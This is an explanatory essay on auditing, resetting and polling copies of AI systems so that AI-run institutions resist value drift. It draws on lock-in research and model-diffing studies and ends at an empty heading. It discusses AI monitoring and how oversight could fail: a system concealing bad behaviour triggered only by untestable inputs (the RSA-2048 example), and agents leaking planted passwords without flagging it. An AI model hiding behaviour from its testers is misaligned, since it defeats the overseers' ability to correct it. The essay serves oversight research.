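# Keeping AI institutions true to their original values: reference-copy audits, periodic resets and votes among copies

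## What are the three mechanisms, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Institutions often outlive their founders but seldom keep their founders' purposes. Members die or retire, and their successors hold other views. New technologies favour new values, foreign powers conquer states, and insiders overthrow governments. Some writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, argue that an organisation run by AI could avoid most of these causes of change. Software does not age, and its owners can store it, copy it and compare the copies.

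Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue at length in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal could be, for example, a ban on weapons of mass destruction or reverence for a particular religion. An AI institution of this kind has a fixed goal or constitution, and AI systems do its essential work. Such an institution could bring about lock-in, which the paper defines as an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is much less uncertain.

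To last that long, the institution has to store its values without loss, keep acting on them, and withstand outsiders. Audits against a stored original, periodic resets and votes among copies are all meant to keep it acting on its values, which even perfect storage can't ensure.

### Storing values

A written constitution records only a little of what its writers thought. The Bible's writers, for example, did not write down enough for anyone now to work out what they would have thought of a moral problem that modern technology created. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing an AI system instead of a text. The system could spend a long time learning the founders' views and discussing edge cases with them, and the institution could later put new questions to it.

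Keeping stored data intact is mostly a matter of error correction. Bits occasionally flip by accident, and the simplest remedy is to store several copies of each bit and use the majority value. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. Finnveden calculated this using a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed that the computer resets every group of copies to its majority value once a day.

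With one copy, a given bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies, the group fails only if two of them flip on the same day, so the risk falls to about 2 in 10 billion per bit. A petabyte holds so many bits that this would still leave about a million errors. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving. Earthquakes and careless deletions need a separate defence. If each storage site has a one in a thousand chance of failing on any day, and staff replace a lost site within a day, five sites give a 99.96% chance that at least one is always working. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage, which is a modest amount if the institution is this careful only with a few crucial files.

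These figures assume that somebody keeps supplying electricity and new hardware for a billion years, and that errors are independent of one another. A meteor strike on a computer would violate the second assumption, because it changes all the bits together, and no code inside that computer can correct the errors.

The first step towards such an archive already has a modest present-day counterpart. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. (Weights are the stored numbers that determine how a neural network responds to an input.)

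### Why perfect storage is not enough

Suppose a donor leaves money for a scholarship fund to help gifted students who could not otherwise afford university, and AI systems read the applications. Many machines run the same weights at once. Each running copy is an *instance*. Its *context* is what it is currently working from, such as today's application, the school's letter and the fund's instructions. Its *persistent memory* is the notes it carries from one application to the next. The *reference copy* is the version the trustees tested before the fund opened and then stored as the standard for its values. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) uses "instance" in much the same way, for one running process together with its live context, so a second process running the same context counts as a different individual.

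Now suppose one instance keeps notes for ten years on which scholars dropped out. Dropouts come more often from poor households, and as the notes pile up, the instance begins to prefer applicants with some family money. No bit has flipped, each note may be accurate, and each small adjustment may have looked sensible at the time, but the fund has stopped serving the people it was for. This is *value drift*, a change in what an instance aims at that the original version would not endorse.

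Error correction cannot catch a change in values that arises through learning. An error-correcting code repairs bits that differ from what the computer last wrote, but here the computer wrote the new preference exactly as its program specified, so the code will protect it as well as it protected the old one. Finnveden and colleagues write that an AI pursuing a goal in the world has to learn facts and revise its rules of thumb, and that it is hard to be confident this learning will never change its values.

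Experiments with current language models give some support to the worry, even when the weights stay fixed. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored memories about a user shift a model's reasoning on questions with no checkable answer, by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations depending on the model. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that the assistant's character drifts over long programming sessions. Some models changed almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. These shifts in expressed reasoning or manner fall short of a change of goals, but they show that accumulated text can alter behaviour without any malfunction.

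Weights may not stay fixed either. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights after training, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own. They tested it by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. This ability would be useful to an institution whose staff must cope with centuries of new circumstances, but it would also give their values another way to drift.

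The problem would go away if an AI kept its goals in a separate file that learning never touched, because the institution could protect that file with ordinary error correction and let everything else change. A reader asked in the forum discussion whether stable values would then be the default, with no need for a special institution. Finnveden agreed that this design would make most of the section on the stability of goals irrelevant. He and his coauthors did not want to rely on it, though, because the only general intelligence anybody has seen so far is human, and humans seem to hold their values as a scattered mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Current language models don't have a goal file either, because the same weights store their knowledge, their skills and whatever values they have.

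### The three mechanisms

So the authors take it that individual AI systems might sometimes change their goals, and ask how the institution could stay on course anyway.

An *audit* compares a running instance's files, behaviour, decisions or internal workings with those of the reference copy. For a novel or high-stakes case, the institution can also start a fresh reference copy, brief it on the facts and ask it to rule. This *judge copy* has had no chance to drift before the case.

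A *reset* returns an instance to an earlier, tested state and discards what it has accumulated since. The scholarship reader would lose its ten years of notes and the preference that grew out of them.

In a *vote*, many instances with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question independently, and the institution follows the majority. If one reader has turned against poor applicants because of the cases it happened to handle, the others outvote it.

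An audit has to find drift before anyone can act on it, whereas a reset removes even drift that nobody has noticed. A vote needs no stored original, but it helps only while most of the voters still hold the original values. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting could eliminate drift that is "effectively random". If every reader had studied the same dropout figures, they might all have moved the same way, and a vote would not have corrected the change.

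The judge copy can be misled by its briefing. A copy that has been inactive for a thousand years knows nothing about the case, and whoever explains it can slant the account. The proposed remedy is to activate several copies, brief them in different ways, let some of them comment on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss what to do. This makes the ruling depend less on any one briefing, but a person or an AI still has to assemble the facts.

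Designing a reset means deciding what to restore, since an instance is more than its weights. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, distinguishes an agent's original training, its later alignment training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights while in use. In a small test, Tallam restored an agent's original self-description but left its memory alone, and about two-thirds of the shift in its behaviour remained. A reset can therefore leave drift in place if it doesn't restore every part where the drift is stored.

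Some jobs need more context than frequent resets allow, and for those Finnveden and colleagues propose supervision by other AI systems. They add that if certain inputs reliably led AI systems astray and no redesign helped, a conservative institution could, as a last resort, keep its systems away from those inputs. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or technological progress altogether. A commenter in the forum discussion doubted that any filter could pick out all the reasoning that might exploit a flaw in an AI's thinking. The reply was that an institution could manage it "by being unreasonably conservative", with most AIs doing narrow jobs, a few working on technology, and none doing anything resembling ethics. The reply added that this seemed a bad idea.

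### Earlier and later versions

Much of the scheme goes back to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, was writing about emulations, software models that mimic particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. A "superorganism" is a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its managers could save the state of one emulation and examine copies of it through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Once satisfied that it was loyal, they could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies. Different experiences might later make the copies diverge, so each would work for a short time before being replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, "preventing ideological drift".

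Shulman found a second use for resets in treaty inspection. Two distrustful states could send joint teams of copies into each other's territory, limit them to short public messages, and regularly reset them to a saved state. Neither side would then need to fear that what the inspectors learned might be used in an attack. The memory loss, a drawback for the scholarship fund, is the purpose of the reset here.

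Holden Karnofsky applied the idea to whole societies in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Cold Takes, 2021). Whoever sets up a virtual environment for a community of digital people might program it to restore both the environment and its inhabitants to an earlier state if particular things change, such as who holds power or which religion dominates. This kind of reset happens only when triggered, so someone must list in advance the changes that matter.

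The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded by Shulman's paper, and responded in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He read Shulman as picturing values as a small static file, cheap to store and to share among the parts of a large system. Hanson thought it far from obvious that a large mind's values separate so easily from the rest of it. Where parts of a system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the divergence might be expensive. He added that species and human organisations share values a good deal on small scales but much less on large ones. The 2022 argument concedes the point about separability, since it is meant to work without a goal file. It offers less of a reply to the point about expense, beyond the expectation that an institution with AGI would be very rich.

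William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives a compact version. A dominant power that wants to fix a constitution indefinitely would align an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would give that AGI the means of enforcement and store copies of its weights in several places. As the AGIs that oversee compliance learn and update their weights, the power would reload the original to check that they still hold their original goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the United States Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

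The comparison shows well how the audit can provide a live answer where lawyers have only a text. It also raises the briefing problem again, because Madison's ghost would need to learn a great deal about the present before giving a useful opinion on it. MacAskill's outline relies almost entirely on the audit and mentions neither routine resets nor votes.

### What the argument takes for granted

All three mechanisms depend on the AI having the right values to begin with, since an audit against a faulty original will miss the fault and a reset will restore it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. They think a solution is likely, given enough time and effort, because lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems would need to be only human-level,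 their values could be similar to the founders' rather than identical, and the methods could be slow and wasteful. In the forum discussion, Finnveden added that the document was not offering new ways to succeed at alignment under realistic time pressure.

The authors allow slow and wasteful methods because they assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which can stop anyone else from running faster, less careful AI. An institution with rivals would have to weigh every audit and reset against the work it could have done in the meantime. MacAskill is less strict about this and thinks individual countries could use the same methods at home, or two countries could use them to enforce a treaty.

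Within these assumptions, the authors consider the steps on storage and on defence against outsiders solid, and the step on keeping AI systems true to their goals "somewhat less certain". They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think an institution could "more likely than not" get rid of practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long in complete stagnation. For a trillion years, they put the chance that stability is feasible at 20% or more, and probably above 50% if no alien civilisation interferes.

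These are judgements about what is technologically feasible. The authors mostly leave aside whether anyone will or should build such an institution. One commenter in the forum discussion thought feasibility was the wrong question, because if the only workable method of lock-in threw away 99% of the universe's potential value, that would be the more important fact. The same commenter then partly withdrew the criticism, reasoning that lock-in had always seemed clearly feasible with extreme losses, and that the open question was whether anyone could achieve it with acceptable losses.

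## How would a running instance be checked against a stored reference copy?

Suppose the trustees of the scholarship fund want to know whether the reader with ten years of notes still judges applications as the reference copy would. They could run four checks, from easiest to hardest: match the files, give both versions the same applications and compare their answers, have a fresh copy judge the reader's decisions, or compare what goes on inside the two networks. The easy checks miss most of what the trustees care about.

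### Matching the files

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The trustees would record the fingerprint of the reference weights when the fund opens and compare it with the fingerprint of each running instance's weights. A match means, for all practical purposes, that the weights are identical. This check catches flipped bits, botched copies and secret retraining without anyone having to understand the network.

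The drifted reader passes a hash check of its weights, because they never changed and its new preference is stored in its notes. The trustees could hash the notes too, but the notes of an instance that is meant to learn will no longer match the reference copy after its first day at work. The trustees couldn't tell from the mismatch whether the instance had recorded an applicant's new address or begun to disfavor the poor.

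Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. *API-TAIL* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which changing the software that runs a model changed its outputs, even though the weights and settings stayed fixed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions two cases from 2025. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. The chatbot Grok had three incidents on X after changes to its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. A hash of the weights would not have detected the problem in either case.

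### Giving both versions the same questions

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two identical copies will answer the same question differently. The trustees therefore need a statistical test of whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares two hypotheses, that the running model behaves exactly as the reference does or that it deviates observably, whether through further training, added instructions or replacement. Researchers developed most of these tests for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. An institution checking its own AI staff has an easier job because it holds both versions.

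*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a fairly simple test. The tester sends the same prompt to both models many times, asking for a single token (a word or part of a word) each time, and records the log-probabilities that each model assigns to the most likely tokens. The tester then averages these for each model and measures the typical gap between the averages. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two models and recalculates the gap. If hardly any shuffle produces a gap as large as the real one, the models differ.

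Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap test that needs only the words a model produces. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero, so that the model always produces the highest-scoring token. They then look for prompts on which two tokens tie. On those prompts the model produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and almost any change to the weights breaks the tie. For a small change to the weights in a direction h, their theory gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test as

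SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀJᵀΣJh,

where τ is the temperature, J describes how the token scores respond to the weights, and Σ describes the spread of the model's output. If one token leads, Σ shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows as the temperature falls, and the change becomes almost impossible to detect. If two tokens tie, Σ does not vanish, and the ratio grows without limit.

Computers round numbers, which makes exact ties common enough that the team found tied prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 commercial services it searched. In laboratory trials, it used five such prompts, three times each. Given an unchanged model and one with a single extra step of training, the test would rank the changed one as more suspicious 87% of the time. The team also monitored 53 services for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. One provider had switched to an entirely different model, according to its public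 log.

Such a test suits staff who should be exact copies. It is less useful for an experienced instance, because it will show a difference as soon as the instance has learned anything. The trustees then need to know how much the instance has changed, and in what way.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, measured the distance. They trained three models of at most about a billion parameters on three tasks in turn: classifying central-bank statements, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After each task they ran the new version on a fixed set of reference questions that never entered the training. They compared its probabilities for the next token with those of the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

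D = Σ p(y) · [log p(y) − log p₀(y)],

where p₀(y) is the probability of token y in the original, p(y) is its probability in the new version, and the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero if the two agree, and it grows as the new version favours tokens that were unlikely in the original.

The distance between Gemma, Google's model, and its original was 3.0 after one task and 8.0 after three. The distances for Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama stayed below 0.7 until the arithmetic training raised them to 3.3 and 3.8. Although these two distances were similar, Qwen still solved about as many arithmetic problems as its original (38% against 37%), while Llama solved about half as many (24% against 51%). So the trustees can use the distance to detect a change, but not to tell whether the change did any harm.

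*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding what has changed between two versions of a model. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two versions differ. Another receives this description with fresh answers and has to identify which version wrote each one. The method keeps only the descriptions that let the second model do this more often than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of descriptions tried. When the researchers planted one of 36 personalities in a model, the method identified the right one in every run, even though the prompts concerned other traits.

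Their trial on edited facts is the most relevant for value drift. The team changed ten facts in a Llama model by altering its weights. Yes-or-no personality tests showed almost no effect, but the model's free-form answers repeatedly digressed to Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which the team traces to the edited facts, one of which concerned the Albanian capital. The answers also endorsed dominance more often and more readily justified harm or deception. The small factual update had apparently changed the model's stated ethics in a way that a questionnaire would not have revealed.

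The method can find only differences that the prompts bring out. On a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, 135 sets of personality prompts yielded no confirmed differences, while 50 sets of prompts about named people and things yielded about ten. Pope and colleagues add that the method compares typical answers, so it may miss rare failures.

### How many tests are enough?

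How rare a failure an audit can find depends on the number of tests. If an instance deviates on a fraction q of inputs, n independent tests all miss the deviation with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the trustees need

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

For a 95% chance of catching a deviation that occurs on one input in a hundred, the trustees need about 300 tests. For one that occurs on one input in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Raising the chance to 99.9% takes roughly 700 and 70,000 tests. If 30,000 tests show no deviation, the trustees can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. That would probably be enough for a fund that reads 50,000 applications a year, which would make at most about five bad decisions. But an institution that makes a billion decisions a year could still be getting 100,000 of them wrong.

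The calculation optimistically assumes that the tests resemble the real work and that the checker recognises every deviation. If the checker notices only half of them, the number of tests doubles. Drift may also be a change in how often the reader gives a certain answer, which no single answer can reveal. Suppose the reference copy turns down 40% of qualified poor applicants because money is short, and the drifted reader turns down 42%. Under the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), the trustees would need roughly 9,500 applications from each version to tell them apart. Giving both versions the same applications reduces the number, because it removes the differences between applicants.

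Auditors can run far fewer tests if they know which cases are most likely to reveal a deviation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing high-stakes situations more heavily than ordinary ones, for example with a simulated crisis or with suspicious behaviour that the instance ought to report. If an instance that reads applications deviates from the reference copy on one in 10,000 overall but on one in 100 from poor districts, testing 300 applications from those districts will probably reveal the problem.

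The tests must also look like ordinary work. The rank-based test uses natural prompts because a dishonest company could spot odd-looking ones and send them to the genuine model. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution can keep its own AI staff from recognising tests. If the testers are at least as capable as the instance, they should notice any clue that would give the test away. If the instance is slightly more capable than its testers, Finnveden and colleagues hope that using several testers with more computing time would be enough.

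### An audit of accumulated memory

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the audit that the fund needs, comparing the same model with accumulated memory and with none. The agents worked as office assistants for an invented medical practice and an invented university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each, and on real mailboxes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. After every 200 messages, the team took a snapshot of the memory and tested it with the same 40 messages. The snapshots were read-only, so the tests could not affect later ones.

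The fixed test messages were essential. On the Enron mail, even the agent without memory made more mistakes over time, because the company was in growing trouble and its mail was becoming more sensitive. Anyone who only counted mistakes would have blamed memory for those caused by the change in the mail.

The team attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if an AI judge found the answer unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory. In one case the system had merged two colleagues' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Each stored message was accurate, as were the dropout notes in the scholarship fund.

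The share of test messages that led to such violations generally rose as memory grew. In the two invented offices, the share reached 30–50% for memory systems that search widely through old material, and often stayed at 10–20% for a system that relies on recent messages. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at about 5–15%. The rise mostly remained when the messages were shuffled, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

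These percentages are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in real offices, because the team drew its harder test set from messages that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. A random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge also raised many false alarms, so the figures are upper limits. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't depend on memory length and so can't have produced the trend.

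A further experiment supports these findings without relying on a judge. The team planted unique strings as passwords in the files of programming agents and searched everything the agents produced for those strings. It then filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes from routine programming work. In all seven combinations of model and agent software, the agents exposed more passwords as the notes grew, and none flagged the problem. The rates are rough because there were only 20 test tasks.

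Leaked passwords and invented severance figures are failures of care or judgement, and can happen without any change in the agent's aims. But the trustees could use almost the same design. Once a year they would copy the reader's notes, run a fixed set of borderline applications with and without them, and check whether the gap between the two runs in awards to poor applicants was widening. Only the notes would differ, so a systematic gap would have to come from them.

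### Putting decisions before a judge copy

A judge copy can review the instance's actual decisions, including those in situations that the test writers didn't anticipate. If the reader rejects an applicant because her parents are poor and records that reason, a fresh copy of the original will object.

The judge copy may well approve a rejection that rests on a respectable reason, such as a weak essay or a late reference. Each of the reader's decisions could be defensible on its own while the year's awards favour richer families, and a judge that sees one file at a time won't notice. The trustees would do better to give the judge copy the same files without the reader's verdicts and compare the two lists of awards, using the statistics from the previous sections. The briefing problem also returns if the judge sees only the reader's own summary of an application.

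The AI judge also makes mistakes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a person check their judge on 855 pairs of answers. The judge attributed a fault to the memory in 161 pairs, and the person agreed in 81 of them. The judge missed no case that the person found, but about half of the faults it reported were wrong. Its most common error was objecting to normal office practice, and it sometimes cited information that was not in the answer. An institution could tolerate this error rate if it checked every alarm a second time, but it could not safely reset or retrain staff based on one judge's finding alone.

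Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution with a complicated goal could make some of the judging easier by leaving the interpretation to a few central judges. It would then check whether everyone else knows how the judges would rule and wants to act accordingly. The knowledge is easy to test. The trustees ask the reader how a judge copy would decide a case, then start a judge copy and compare the answers. The motive is much harder to check, since an instance could predict every ruling correctly and still not care. If the reader and the judge disagree, the trustees still have to decide whether the reader has drifted or has learned something true.

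### Inputs the testers cannot produce

A judge copy sees a bad decision only once the case has arisen. Testing can reveal it earlier, but only if the testers can create the case. Finnveden and colleagues point out that they may be unable to create some cases. A system that could recognise such inputs might behave badly on those alone, and more testing would not help, because the system would never deviate on inputs the testers can produce.

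One example comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that a security company published as a factoring challenge. Anyone can multiply two primes and check whether the result is RSA-2048. But testers who cannot factor the number cannot show its factors to the system, so they cannot test how it would respond to them.

This example assumes a system that is already concealing something, but the other example, an input that unfolds over a long period, does not. If the reader would turn against poor applicants only after forty years of notes, testers in year ten would have to simulate thirty more years of work to find out. A yearly audit of the real notes would catch the change soon after it happened, but not beforehand.

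One of the two replies Finnveden and colleagues offer is that the institution could supervise an instance whenever it receives an input recognisably unlike anything in its tests. This is simple for the factors of RSA-2048, because a short program can check for them. To catch triggers that nobody has thought of, the supervisors would need a broad rule about what counts as unfamiliar, and every broad rule flags a lot of harmless material. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a modest example of such an alarm, which uses what an agent has just retrieved from memory to predict, before the agent answers, whether a violation will follow. It caught 97–98% of violations in the two invented offices but raised many false alarms, and it was built to detect a kind of failure that its designers already understood.

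Their other reply is transparency, which means examining an AI's computations as well as its outputs. Testers could see why an instance behaves well in a test, and would treat it as a warning if the instance was trying to work out whether the situation was real. They might be able to alter its beliefs directly so that it thinks nobody is testing it, then watch what it does. A supervisor could also monitor the parts of the network that represent goals without reading the argument that changed them, and so avoid being persuaded by it too.

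### Comparing the internal workings

Researchers have early tools for comparing two versions of a model, an approach called *model diffing*. Many of these tools use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable topics or habits. Researchers can then look for features that appear only after training.

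A feature found in the trained model may not come from the training, because the new data may have brought out something the model already had. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a way to tell the difference. Researchers adapt the autoencoder first to the original model running on the new data, then to the trained model running on the old data, and finally to the trained model running on the new data. Only a feature that first appears in the last step is likely to come from the training.

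*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a single set of features for both models and gives extra weight to whatever differs between them. The team tested it on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately altered, for instance by teaching them false facts. The method reliably found internal directions that caused the new behaviour and could be used to reduce it.

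*Diff Mining* (2026) compares models' full sets of next-token probabilities, which lie between behaviour and internals. Small shifts in these probabilities can reveal what a model was trained to do, even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour. This is the most encouraging of the results for behaviour triggered by inputs that testers cannot produce, because they would not need the trigger. However, the models were trained towards a definite objective, and ten years of small adjustments might leave a fainter, more scattered trace.

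So far, inspecting a model's internals has not clearly worked better than reading its answers carefully. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved version of the simpler approach, in which a language model describes the differences between two sets of answers, performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. That comparison covers differences that show up in answers. The argument for inspecting internals depends mainly on differences that don't, and there is much less evidence about those.

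These studies compare models before and after training, but the scholarship reader has exactly the same weights as the reference copy. The trustees would instead have to compare the network's activity on the same application with and without the notes. They could at least read the notes, which no one can do with a changed set of weights.

Finnveden and colleagues expect tools for analysing neural networks to improve a great deal, because an institution with AGI could have many copies analyse a single network and could choose AI designs partly because they are easy to analyse. They think it more likely than not that such an institution could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

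### Which side moved?

All of these comparisons assume that the reference copy doesn't change. For more than a century, measurement scientists relied on a reference that may have changed. From 1889, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, kept a platinum-iridium cylinder whose mass defined the kilogram. According to BIPM's *International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK)*, the cylinder defined the kilogram until 20 May 2019 and has six official copies.

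The bureau compared the copies with the prototype only rarely. NIST, the United States' measurement institute, reports that most of the official copies gained mass relative to the prototype, by around 50 micrograms on average over 100 years. The prototype may equally have lost mass, and NIST thinks it more likely that both happened. The weighings could not show which objects had changed, because a balance measures only the difference between two objects. The prototype weighed exactly one kilogram by definition, so officially the copies had changed.

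The bureau's everyday working standards had a different problem. For about two decades after the checks of 1988–1992, the bureau compared them only with one another. In 2014 it took the prototype out of its safe again, compared the working standards with it, and found that the unit of mass they had been used to maintain was off by 35 micrograms. Regular comparisons among the working standards had not revealed this error.

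Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature, so any laboratory with the right equipment can realise the unit for itself. The laboratories' results still don't agree perfectly. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) announced a common value based on the last three comparisons between independent realisations. This value took effect on 1 March 2026 and differs from the previous one by 5 micrograms.

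Most of the prototype's problems don't apply to a stored AI system, because error correction can keep its weights exactly as they were. If two archived copies disagree, the trustees can hash both and compare the results with the fingerprint from the founding to see which copy has changed, as long as nobody has tampered with the record of the fingerprint. The metrologists had no such check, because they could state the prototype's exact mass only by reference to the prototype itself.

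The digital archive preserves the file exactly, but the model's outputs also depend on the machines and software that run it. In two hundred years the trustees will presumably be using different chips and software, and *API-TAIL* shows experimentally that a change of software alone can alter a model's outputs. If the reference copy and the reader then give different answers, the reference copy's outputs may be the ones that have changed, even though its hash still matches. To detect this, the founding trustees could store a large set of test questions along with the probabilities that the reference copy assigned to its answers. Their successors would put the same questions to the reference copy on the new machines. If the answers differed by more than chance would explain while the hash still matched, the machines or the software would be at fault, and the trustees could correct the problem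 before using the reference copy to judge any other copy.

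## When does disagreement with the reference count as drift, and when as learning?

Even a perfectly preserved reference copy can be a poor judge of the present, because it knows nothing that happened after the institution's founders stored it. Suppose several states set up an AI institution to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Its charter forbids nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any other device built to kill large numbers of people. Two hundred years later, nearly everyone carries microscopic machines in the blood that keep their organs working. Three companies control the software, and any of them could kill millions of people with one bad update. The enforcer, an instance with decades of experience, concludes that the ban requires it to take control of the updates.

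A fresh reference copy has no information about such machines, and might object that the charter gives the institution no power over medical equipment. If someone explains the machines to it, it may withdraw the objection, but then it is not quite the copy the founders tested. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the facts a judge needs for a case could cause drift.

Drift is a change that the original version would not endorse, but this definition doesn't specify what the original should know when it judges. The original might reject the takeover before it learns about the machines and endorse it afterwards. If only the uninformed answer counts, almost any adaptation to a new world is drift, but if the informed answer counts, the verdict depends on how the copy was informed.

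### Briefing a copy from the past

A few research teams have built language models trained only on old text, which give some idea of what a very old reference copy would be like. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. In a test using short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, the model gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. When shown examples of computer programs and asked to write new ones, it managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Its best effort turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. An AGI would presumably learn much more from a briefing, since talkie is weak even by the standards of current models.

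The wording of a briefing can matter as well as its content. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave their model a multiple-choice test of common sense. It scored about 36% with or without the questions on modern topics. Rewriting the remaining questions in nineteenth-century prose raised its score to 40% and lowered that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from 66% to 54%. An institution that briefs an old copy in present-day language could therefore mistake the copy's confusion for disagreement.

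The institution might prefer to retrain the reference copy, giving it modern knowledge without changing its values. Luo and colleagues were instead trying to keep modern material out, but their experience suggests that knowledge and values would be hard to separate. Despite heavy filtering, facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into their model. They traced both leaks to long-running publications that the filter had dated by their first year. Leaked facts are fairly easy to find, because a tester can ask about later events. The team warns that later social values may have leaked in too, and that these are harder to detect because someone has to draw out the relevant answers and judge them. Levine and colleagues had a current Claude model grade talkie's answers during training, and an earlier, smaller version of talkie emerged from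 this training writing in the numbered lists of modern web articles.

Reading a briefing doesn't change the copy's weights, but it can still change the copy's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 questions about political issues such as gun control, before and after the models read long texts by conservative or progressive writers. Although nobody asked the models to change their minds, their stated positions changed in 7% of cases for the steadiest model and 27% for the least steady, Grok 4. For conservative texts, longer reading generally produced larger changes, so a short briefing may influence a judge less, though the judge also learns less from it.

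When the models found their own reading, their stated positions changed less often, in 2–11% of cases. In practical tasks where each option implied a political stance, it made little difference whether the reading was assigned or self-chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its choice in 26% of cases after assigned reading and 24% after its own research. Letting a judge copy research a case for itself may therefore stabilize its stated positions more than its actions. These figures don't show how much of the change was drift, because a good argument should sometimes change a model's position.

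A copy may also reject a true briefing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery. After going online, it accepted the date and apologised.

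A judge copy should be suspicious because somebody might want to deceive it, but if it distrusts every briefing, it can't judge anything new. Access to an archive would help if the copy knew when to consult it, but current systems are unreliable at deciding when to look things up. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* attributes ChatGPT's inconsistent answers about the American attack on Caracas in January 2026 to inconsistent decisions about when to search the web.

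### Three signs of drift

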